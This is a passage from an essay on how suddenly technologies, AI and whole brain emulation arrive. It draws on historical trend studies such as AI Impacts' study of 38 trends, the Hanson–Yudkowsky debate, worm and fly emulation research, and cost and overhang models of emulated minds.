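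The wheeled suitcase didn't have to cross a threshold, though. Anyone who had fitted bad wheels to a suitcase fifty years earlier could have sold it, but people weren't looking for the idea. Christiano's argument assumes that many people are searching. That assumption can also fail in a large field, if thousands of people work on one approach and almost nobody works on the one that succeeds.

AI Impacts sets aside measures that nobody is trying to improve. Its example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest. One reason it gives is that the number would not have jumped if anybody had cared about it, which comes close to assuming what is in dispute.

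Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, more like a brain than today's language models, to look unimpressive until its developers have nearly finished. He thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it from its first remarkable results to far beyond human ability. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with a version of Christiano's argument. He argued that developers would first get a weak and inefficient form of the new method to work by running it on huge numbers of chips, or by combining it with language models. He expected someone with a large data centre to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a single gaming chip.

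Byrnes answered that a new method impresses nobody until it does something that existing AI cannot. On this view, existing AI creates the threshold because it already does everything that early versions of the new method could do. The better existing AI is, the higher the threshold, and the fewer people will notice the new method before it crosses it. Greenblatt's reply is persuasive if early versions can improve existing systems without having to replace them.

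In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that whether a working but worse version comes first can depend on how people build the machine. Engineers arrived at the modern steam engine by improving cruder engines, each of which did some work. Someone who took a modern engine apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

### Thirty-eight trends

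The best-known attempt to find out how often progress jumps is the AI Impacts study of past technologies, summarised in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*. The researchers gathered inventions that they or others suspected of having caused a jump, and in 2015 they offered a bounty for suggestions, so the cases were not a random sample. For each invention, they looked for a measure with enough historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

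They measured each jump in years of earlier progress and called it "robust" if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They also had to decide whether each trend had been growing in a straight line or exponentially. The choice of curve can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve, which headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

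Of the 38 trends, AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20, and at least one that was both robust and larger than a century in 12, or 32 per cent. Ten events produced all of these large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | What changed | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | From about 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
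| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | From over a week to hours | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About five times heavier | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Far faster than the first cable | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | From about 1 mile to 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
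| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Nearly twice the old record | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per unit weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times TNT | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | From hours to minutes | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

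On average, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 38 per cent.

The 32 per cent comes from technologies that were suggested as likely to have jumped, so it is not an estimate of how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound, because a sample chosen this way is very unlikely to understate the true share. The bound is loose partly because the researchers could have missed jumps, since some of their data covered short periods. They also left out of the 32 per cent any jump whose earlier trend was too unclear to judge. English book prices, for example, fell sharply after the printing press arrived, but the records are too poor to show that the fall was exceptional.

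A technology can also jump far ahead of its trend on some measure without a threshold effect, that is, without suddenly being worth much more than the machines before it. The Paris Gun and the steamship *Great Eastern* both did this. The Germans used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it sent a small shell very high and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Its builders seem to have wanted mainly to frighten people, and earlier gunmakers may have had no reason to build one. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds.

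A threshold is easiest to see in five of the ten events: the two telegraph cables, the flight, the missile and the bomb. Like the ten-span bridge, a cable is useless until it is complete. In 1865, a year before the second successful cable, a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when the cable broke and its end sank, and it carried no messages. These five events account for large, robust jumps in four of the 38 trends, and three of those four trends are speeds across the same ocean. So even in a collection chosen for its jumps, only about one trend in ten had a large jump with an obvious threshold.

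The result also depends on what people choose to measure. The jump of two thousand years applies to a message of 140 characters. The first cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, and a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable did not speed up long reports.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Including less certain jumps, Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend in these features, compared with 0.7 per trend in the others. This fits the idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. The support is modest because the researchers sorted the trends by judgment and the categories contain very different things.

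Several famous inventions, including penicillin, produced no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell a great deal around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. A slightly worse drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet" and later forgotten, had come first and worked about as well for patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less terrible to take.

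Grace also found that jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress, rather than a return to the old rate from a higher level.

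### Flight, missiles and bombs

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber in about 16 hours.

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The record then jumped by sixteen years' worth of improvements in speed at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright Flyer, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

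This was abrupt for anyone waiting to cross the Atlantic by air. But aeroplanes with less range had already been useful elsewhere, above all in the First World War, and the makers of bombers had paid for much of the improvement. Christiano's generalisation therefore holds for aeroplanes as a whole, but not for Atlantic crossings. A technology that develops gradually can still become usable for a particular job suddenly, and the people in that job may have had little reason to follow its progress.

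The missile of 1957 is a purer case, because physics required the jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, weapons had until then crossed the ocean no faster than the vehicles that people piloted. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it goes fast. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance

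R = v²/g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its average speed over the ground is √(gR/2). For a distance of 1,600 miles, this is about 7,000 knots. A missile that could cross the Atlantic at all therefore had to be at least ten times as fast as any aircraft that could do so. The Soviet R-7, the first to manage the range, averaged about 10,000 knots. It reduced the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

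Grace points out that an observer could have anticipated this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed at which a rocket can reach another continent. The two separate trends therefore gave years of warning of a jump that the combined record did not show in advance. She makes the point with hindsight, and a forecaster in 1950 would have had to guess that rockets were the thing to watch. That guess would have had some basis, since missiles with too little range to cross an ocean had already been used as weapons when Germany fired V-2 rockets at London in 1944.

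Nuclear weapons come closest to what Yudkowsky has in mind, and Christiano regards them as the biggest exception to his rule. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. Grace lists four things that may explain the sudden jump to 4,500 times that of TNT. Fission releases a kind of energy that chemical explosives cannot. The American government spent about $23 billion on the project, in 2018 dollars. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. Finally, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so a bomb with slightly too little uranium would fail rather than produce a slightly smaller explosion.

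Even so, a government that wanted to destroy a city in 1945 already had a worse way to do it, though perhaps not a more expensive one. Hundreds of bombers carrying ordinary bombs had burned Hamburg and Tokyo. The atomic bomb suddenly increased the damage a single aircraft could do.

The atomic bomb changed the cost-effectiveness of explosives little at first, but its jump in power per weight crossed a single technical threshold that changed which other weapons made sense. Long-range missiles became worth building, since hardly anyone would pay to send a few tonnes of TNT across the Atlantic. An air force that could get only a few planes past the enemy's defences also gained far more from the bomb than its price suggested.

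### A broader sample, and who sees the progress

Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, others have tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies in general. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

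Sempere worked mostly from Wikipedia articles and his own judgment, so he allowed for the chance that a closer study would confirm only a third of the 12. That would leave four technologies in 50, which he rounded up to about 10 per cent.

A researcher from AI Impacts then compared the two lists. The group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably had a big jump, and had confirmed a jump in three of them. Applying that proportion to his 24 per cent also gives about 10 per cent. Seven cases is a very small sample, but the agreement is some reason to think that the true share is well below 32 per cent.

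The same researcher doubted that the entries on Sempere's list were comparable. Some were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, any of which might jump, and many of those jumps would matter little outside a small part of the field. A jump at some point in a technology's history also tells us little about whether it jumped when it first became important, which is what matters for abrupt arrival. The chance of a jump at that moment should be lower than the chance of one at some point in its history.

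Both studies suggest a rate of about one large jump per thousand years for each trend or technology, or 0.1 per cent a year. Taken literally, this means a chance of about 1 per cent in any decade. But AI Impacts' records include centuries in which almost nothing changed, and a large jump was unlikely in those years because any progress was unlikely. When people make a lot of progress in a short time, the share of progress that came from large jumps, 14 per cent, is a better guide than the yearly rate.

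Another reader of Sempere's essay thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless. This reader argued that with enough archives and hindsight, anyone can find a measure on which an upheaval looks smooth. A few specialists may have watched that measure rise for years, but that didn't help people who had never heard of it. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

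Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth measures, and gave radar as an example. Engineers produced several versions during the Second World War, including useful early ones, but they improved it so quickly that he still counted it as a discontinuity. Counts of discontinuities therefore include technologies whose makers had plenty of practice with inferior models. The engineers and the navies that used their radar got this practice, but German submarine crews saw only the results.

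## Whether an almost correct brain emulation would be worth anything

Hanson expects most technologies, including most AI, to improve through many small, useful steps, but he makes an exception for brain emulation. He said in 2011 that an almost correct emulation would be worthless, while a correct one would be as capable as the person whose brain it copied. Whether he was right depends partly on facts about brains, some of which researchers have begun to gather from worms and flies.

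### What an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer.

To scan a brain with current methods, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a single electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to photograph them all.

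The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how readily each neuron fires (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The makers have to get these from a model of how brain cells behave. That model also needs the rules by which a brain changes, because a copy without them can react but can't learn. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons gain and lose connections over days and weeks.

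The same 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because storing the state of all its synapses takes several petabytes of memory. The emulation would also need a simulated body or a robot, since people who go without sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days.

The qualities of a brain emulation's ingredients multiply together, like those of the tasks in Kremer's theory of production. An emulation needs a scan to supply a person's memories and a cell model to run the scan, so even a perfect version of one is useless without the other.

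### Hanson's claim

In the debate transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson called emulation the most likely way for the contents of human heads to end up in silicon. He said that until an emulation functions, "you just have shit, because it doesn't work", but once it does, it works as well as anyone in the audience, and its owner can make many more. He compared this to receiving a signal from aliens. The listeners hear only noise until somebody works out the code, and then they learn technological secrets at high speed.

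Yudkowsky agreed, and restated the point as a step in a curve. He said that laboratories all over the world might have very similar technology, but only the one that had put in an extra year of work would have a functioning emulation.

Some signals fit Hanson's comparison better than others. A well-encrypted message stays gibberish if one digit of the key is wrong, but a radio tuned slightly off its station still plays the programme through a hiss. For his conclusion to follow, a brain has to be more like the encrypted message. His argument seems to rest on three premises:

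1. The makers copy the brain without understanding how it produces thought.
2. Errors in the copy destroy its function and do not merely reduce it.
3. Nobody pays for a copy that does not work.

If the first is false, the makers could use what they understand to build something simpler that runs. If the second is false, early emulations would be dim or forgetful workers, and people would get used to them. If the third is false, early emulations would have users of some kind even if they could not do a job.

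### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom treat the first premise as a hypothesis that the whole project depends on. The makers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If the brain relies on rhythmic waves of activity, for example, a correct model of its cells will produce the waves, and the programmers do not need to know what the waves are for.

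Copying a brain piece by piece makes a threshold more likely, as it would with a steam engine. Someone who copies an engine this way does not know which pieces are optional, and may not know why the copy fails to start if it does.

But Sandberg and Bostrom also accept that emulating a brain takes some understanding of it, because the makers have to know which data matter and how to test the result. The neuroscientist Randal Koene thought their plan still gave this too little weight. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and neglected system identification, which means using an unknown component's inputs and outputs to work out the rule it follows.

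Later experiments on worms support his view. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the wiring map predicted, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals they release outside the synapses. Anyone who copied only the map would have unknowingly left out this chemical signaling.

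The makers of a brain emulation will have to understand cells and small circuits rather well, even if they don't understand thought. This lets them compare a model neuron with a real neuron, and a model retina with a real retina, years before they have a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina as an early target because it is easy to reach and fairly well understood. These tests would catch many faults early, but a team whose parts had all passed could still find that the whole emulation did nothing sensible.

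### Scattered damage and shared errors

The obvious objection to the second premise is that damaged brains often work. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. Worms also seem to tolerate differences in wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and both behave normally. However, each worm grew as a working whole, so this does not prove that random rewiring would be harmless.

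In an injured brain, the surviving cells still follow the right rules. An emulation is more likely to have a mistake in its cell model, which the computer repeats in every cell of the same type. These faults would not be independent of each other, whereas the earlier calculation, in which a product tolerated 50 faults in 1,000 parts, assumed that they were.

If an emulated neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and each is wrong by about 10 per cent in a random direction, the errors nearly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by only 0.1 per cent. If every input is instead 10 per cent too strong, the total is also 10 per cent too strong.

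Neurons also excite one another, so a shared error can compound. Suppose each round of activity should produce an equal amount in the next. An emulation that made each round 1 per cent too strong would reach 2.7 times the correct level of activity after 100 rounds, and one that made it 1 per cent too weak would fall to 37 per cent of that level. Real brains have inhibitory neurons and other controls that keep activity within bounds. An emulation that copied these controls correctly would have the same protection, but its makers could get them wrong too.

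Drugs are the closest thing to a shared error in a living person, since a drug acts on every cell that has the right receptor. General anaesthetics stop thought altogether, but milder drugs have smaller effects. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes from such evidence that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably be coherent and recognisable but altered, perhaps "effectively drunk or insane". That would be a disaster for the person, but the emulation's output would still be far from random noise.

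Errors smaller than the brain's own noise should not matter, because they would produce only behaviour that the original might have produced anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the makers can ignore fine detail if the brain has scale separation, meaning a level that can be emulated without tracking the detail below it. Computers have such a level, since someone can emulate a chip by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents underneath. A turbulent fluid does not, because small eddies change the large ones. If no such level exists in the brain, they say, emulation is infeasible. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that it does exist, somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

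An emulation's value also depends on how long it behaves sensibly. The rules that govern a neuron from one millisecond to the next seem fairly robust, and researchers have tested them for decades. They know much less about the rules for learning, so most current models leave those out. A human emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no lasting memories. It could still be useful. If it stayed sensible for ten minutes, its owner could give it ten-minute jobs and restart it from the same state each time. Better rules would extend that period to an hour or a day and let it do more kinds of work.

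The second premise is therefore too strong as a statement about brains. But shared errors also help Hanson's argument, since they are sometimes very quick to fix because changing one rule repairs every cell that uses it. Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model of the entire fly brain in 2024. Mineault explains that they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single number, found by trial and error. A human emulation will need far more than one number, but its last serious fault could still be a single wrong rule, and the emulation might then go from incoherent to coherent the day somebody corrects it.

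### Who would pay for an unfinished emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes a ladder of achievements:

| Level | What the makers have |
|---|---|
| 1a | A list of the brain's parts and their properties |
| 1b | A complete scan of a brain |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | A running model with the basic activity of a brain, such as sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | A model that behaves and learns like a normal member of the species |
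| 5 | A model of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | An emulation that can fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks in a job |
| 6b | An emulation with conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | An emulation that is the same person as the original |

Hanson was talking about level 6a, at which an emulation can replace a worker. The lower levels also have uses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a parts list to help neuroscientists much as genome databases have helped cell biologists. They thought drug researchers would want virtual test animals, which would be faster and cheaper than live ones and might avoid some of the ethical controversy. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) adds the study of how neurological diseases arise. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains*, proposed a complete virtual insect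 as an intermediate goal and argued that one could be feasible within 20 years.

People do pay for unfinished emulations, but not much. The 2026 memo puts spending on emulation research at perhaps the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Max Schons, who co-wrote their report, guesses in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and a first human one tens of billions. At $30 million a year, spending $30 billion would take a thousand years. Success with small animals would probably attract more money, but research funding alone seems unlikely to cover a human emulation. Whoever pays for the later stages will probably do so because they expect a finished emulation to be valuable.

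Another possible early product is a cheap approximation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably invent one, because the diary contains much less information than the diarist's brain.

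Researchers can also train approximations on recordings of brains. One group trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the best of them could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell gradually, by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of the data, with no sign of a threshold. The group would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict activity for the full test, which lasted about two minutes.

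Such approximations could give customers some of what they want from an emulation long before one exists, and so make a flawed emulation harder to sell. Byrnes made the same point about new kinds of AI, which impress nobody until they can do something that existing AI cannot. A slightly confused emulated clerk might have found work in a world without language models. Today, the chips needed to run him could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the memo's estimate. According to the memo, even a perfect emulation probably could not compete with AI at ordinary mental work, and would be useful only where someone needs a particular person. If so, a working emulation would be worth much less than Hanson supposed.

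Partial knowledge of the brain might also help researchers build other kinds of AI. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, AI developers might use them as a general learning system. The research would then be useful well before an emulation existed, but it would produce an AI without any person's memories or values. This is a concern for anyone who favours emulation because a copied human seems safer than an artificial mind. How much emulation research would speed up AI is very uncertain. The 2026 memo estimates that $100 million of it would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. A single important discovery about how the cortex learns could make that estimate much too low.

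### Worm, fly, mouse and human

By late 2026, researchers had come closest with the smallest brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Simulated | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several animals | 136 neurons in detail, with a body | Crawling towards an attractive chemical |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain; 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | Both | The whole brain with simplified neurons, and a body with leg muscles | Walking, turning and grooming |
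| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring | None from a whole brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of real speed | None |

Biologists published the worm's wiring map in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated body that crawls, but signals run only from its nervous system to its muscles, so the model worm cannot react to what it touches. BAAIWorm (2024) also sends sensory signals back to the nervous system. The paper compares five model neurons with electrical recordings from real ones, the network's activity with images of living worms' brains, and the body's zigzag path with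 the paths of real worms. But the model's connection strengths were fitted to the recorded activity, and it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and no learning.

This history supports part of what Hanson said, because researchers had the worm's complete wiring diagram for decades and could not use it to emulate the worm. It does not support the comparison with an undeciphered signal, because biologists used the diagram throughout that time to plan and interpret experiments.

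In flies, working behaviour has appeared one piece at a time. Shiu's model correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming, although its neurons are all identical. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly has no rules for changing its synapses, so it cannot remember anything. Researchers published the male map in the journal *Cell* that September, and enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned one track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

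A team at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) that behaviour alone is a poor test of an emulation. They connected a map of a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't have come from a faithful copy of anything, and the trained network must have been mainly responsible for it.

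A better test is whether neural activity in the model matches activity in the animal. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a model that links the fly's wiring map to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that when the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord fired in a pattern like that in living flies. When they activated those same neurons while the digital fly was walking forward, it turned. The second result is stronger evidence because it tests what the neurons do as well as when they fire.

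The fly results suggest that an emulation can work partly before it works fully, but they may not carry over to people. Mineault explains that fly brains differ little between individuals and that their wiring accounts for most of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. An employer would want an emulated engineer for what she has learned, and no whole-brain simulation has yet reproduced something that a particular animal learned.

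For mammals, the work has barely begun. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in their cubic millimetre of human cortex and fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. Schons cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Software is now making the checking much cheaper. The simulation with 86 billion neurons was mainly a test of computers, since nobody has a map of the synapses in a whole human brain. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

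### Whether a worse emulation would come first

Christiano's general view is that people make a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* asks whether he would accept Hanson's exception for brain emulation. The answer depends on what makes the earlier emulation worse.

An emulation might be slower or more expensive than a human. At 1/120 of human speed, it would take four months to do a day's thinking. Doubling its speed would about double its value, and each fall in the price of chips would bring in new customers. Christiano's argument works well here, but only if the makers get the scan and the cell model right while computing power is still scarce. If chips are already cheap when they do, nobody will need to build the slow version.

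A less faithful emulation might be confused, or unable to remember that morning's meeting. An employer would have little use for such an engineer, especially at tens of thousands of dollars an hour. A flawed emulation could do some short, simple jobs, but other machines already do many of them cheaply. Hanson is probably right, then, that there is a threshold for replacing a worker. But much of it comes from the price of running an emulation and competition from other machines, and less from the fragility of brains than he suggested.

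A brain emulation doesn't have to reach a threshold of accuracy to be useful for research. If a model fly turns left when a real one would turn right, its makers learn that something is missing and can look for it. A faulty emulation of a mouse could be very valuable to researchers for the same reason.

Neuroscientists would therefore probably see working animal emulations for years before any emulation could hold a job. Much of their work is public, so anyone who followed it could see them too. The animal emulations would be less useful for predicting when the last faults in a human emulation would be fixed. The 2026 memo estimates that each round of building and testing a mouse emulation would take weeks to months, even with help from AI far more capable than people. If only a few shared errors remained, it might take months to get from an emulation too confused to employ to one that could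 do the job of the person it was copied from.

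## How suddenly working brain emulations would spread

Even if a human brain emulation goes from confused to employable within months, it may have little effect on the economy at first. An emulation that does a lawyer's work for $50,000 an hour would not take clients from human lawyers. How sudden the wider effects are depends on the emulation's hourly cost when it first works and on how many groups can run one.

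### Which component is ready last

In the 2011 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson said that how suddenly emulations would spread depends on which of their three components is ready last: computing power, scanning, or the model of how brain cells behave.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first human emulations are slow or costly, and people see them running for years before chips become cheap enough for emulations to compete for jobs.

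If scanning is the last technology to be ready, outsiders can see completion coming, because they can estimate roughly what scanning a whole brain would cost from the speed and price of microscopes. Hanson expected a big consortium to pay for the final scan once it was cheap enough. The scale of the work supports his view that the project would be visible. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, one to two thousand laboratory workers and $1–2 billion worth of microscope parts. But several companies and governments could pay for that without partners. Shared ownership also wouldn't make the effects gradual, because if computing has been cheap for years when the consortium finishes, its members can run a great many copies at once.

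Hanson thought brain emulations would be more disruptive if the cell model came last, because nobody can predict when researchers will work out the missing rules. Meanwhile, scans accumulate and chips get cheaper. This may create a computing overhang, in which there is more cheap computing power than the new program needs, so many copies can run as soon as it works. The last missing rule could fit on a page, so its discoverer might not have to build anything large, and rivals who learned of it could catch up quickly.

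Hanson considered an overhang relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other two components were ready. Yudkowsky replied that even a single emulation would absorb everything in a person's head at great speed. Hanson agreed, but said that without cheap copies this would not give the emulation's owner huge economic power.

### What an hour of emulated work costs

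Some illustrative figures show how much the starting price matters. Suppose the first emulation thinks at human speed and costs $1,000 an hour to run, and the cost halves every two years. It undercuts a worker who earns w dollars an hour after

2 × log₂(1,000/w) years.

Emulations begin to compete with lawyers who charge $400 in less than three years, with engineers who earn $100 in six to seven years, and with workers who earn $30 in about ten. They therefore enter the labour market one profession at a time, and people in lower-paid professions can watch what happens to the others.

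Now suppose the same emulation first works at 3 cents an hour. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing could run 3.8 million copies round the clock, compared with about 114 at $1,000 an hour. Human wages would fall with the price of emulations, as Hanson argued in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), because few employers would pay a person more than an equally good substitute costs.

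In a guest post for the 2008 exchange, the economist James Miller imagined an even more expensive start. A group with $300 million might rent $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours, just to prove that its emulation worked. If the emulation took ten seconds to do one second of thinking, each hour of thought would cost $3 million. If that price halved every two years, it would take 33 years to reach $30.

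Miller thought that once people had seen a working emulation, they would know that cheap ones were coming, and governments would spend trillions of dollars trying to develop them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly for safety, but each would gain by hurrying, regardless of what the other did.

The price could also fall much faster than chips improve. Hanson expected the first successful team to cut costs by several powers of ten quite easily, by trying shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. A thousandfold saving equals about ten halvings of the price, or 20 years of progress in the example above. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the emulated brain worked, and said that anyone who did understand it could also make the emulation smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include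 far more detail than it needed. If he is right, expensive computing provides less protection than he suggested, because the years of warning would shrink to the time it takes to find the shortcuts.

An employer with cheap computing could also buy speed. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that cost would rise in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. On that assumption, a thousand times the money would buy either a thousand copies or one copy that thinks a thousand times as fast. The 2026 memo estimates that current connections between chips would limit emulations to about five times human speed. The chips have to exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond of emulated time. At 100 times human speed, they would have one microsecond for each exchange, which is about as long as a signal takes to make a round trip between machines. So for some time, an overhang would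 provide many emulations but not very fast ones.

### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might arrive and how often there would be an overhang. He generated 100,000 imaginary futures and counted the results. Each future came from the same steps:

1. Pick the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This sets the computing power required.
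2. Pick a budget for computers between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random selection of past data on computing prices, and find the date when the budget buys enough power.
4. Pick a date within the next 30 years when large-scale research begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to turn scans into a working model varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
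5. Take the latest of the three dates as the date of the first emulation.

An emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the futures that produced one, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. The last requirement met was computing power in 56 per cent, the brain model in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Like Hanson, Sandberg expected plenty of warning if computing power came last. If the brain model came last, a breakthrough could come when the public thought the field had been stuck for years.

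He measured the overhang by how many emulations could run on $1 million worth of computers on the day the first one worked. He assumed that emulations could compete with human workers at roughly one per million dollars. If computing came last, the result was always between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the project had only just been able to afford its machine. In the other cases, the most typical results were below 1,000, but a quarter reached several billion and a tenth reached 10¹⁶.

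The largest figures deserve little weight. At the top of Sandberg's 90 per cent range for 2100, a dollar buys about 3 × 10⁵² operations a second. He also cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of computer that uses single atoms as bits, so a dollar would have to buy trillions of kilograms of computer running near that limit. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

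His results also changed a great deal when he used other forecasts of computing power:

| Forecast | Median arrival, if it arrives | Futures where computing never suffices | Component that comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
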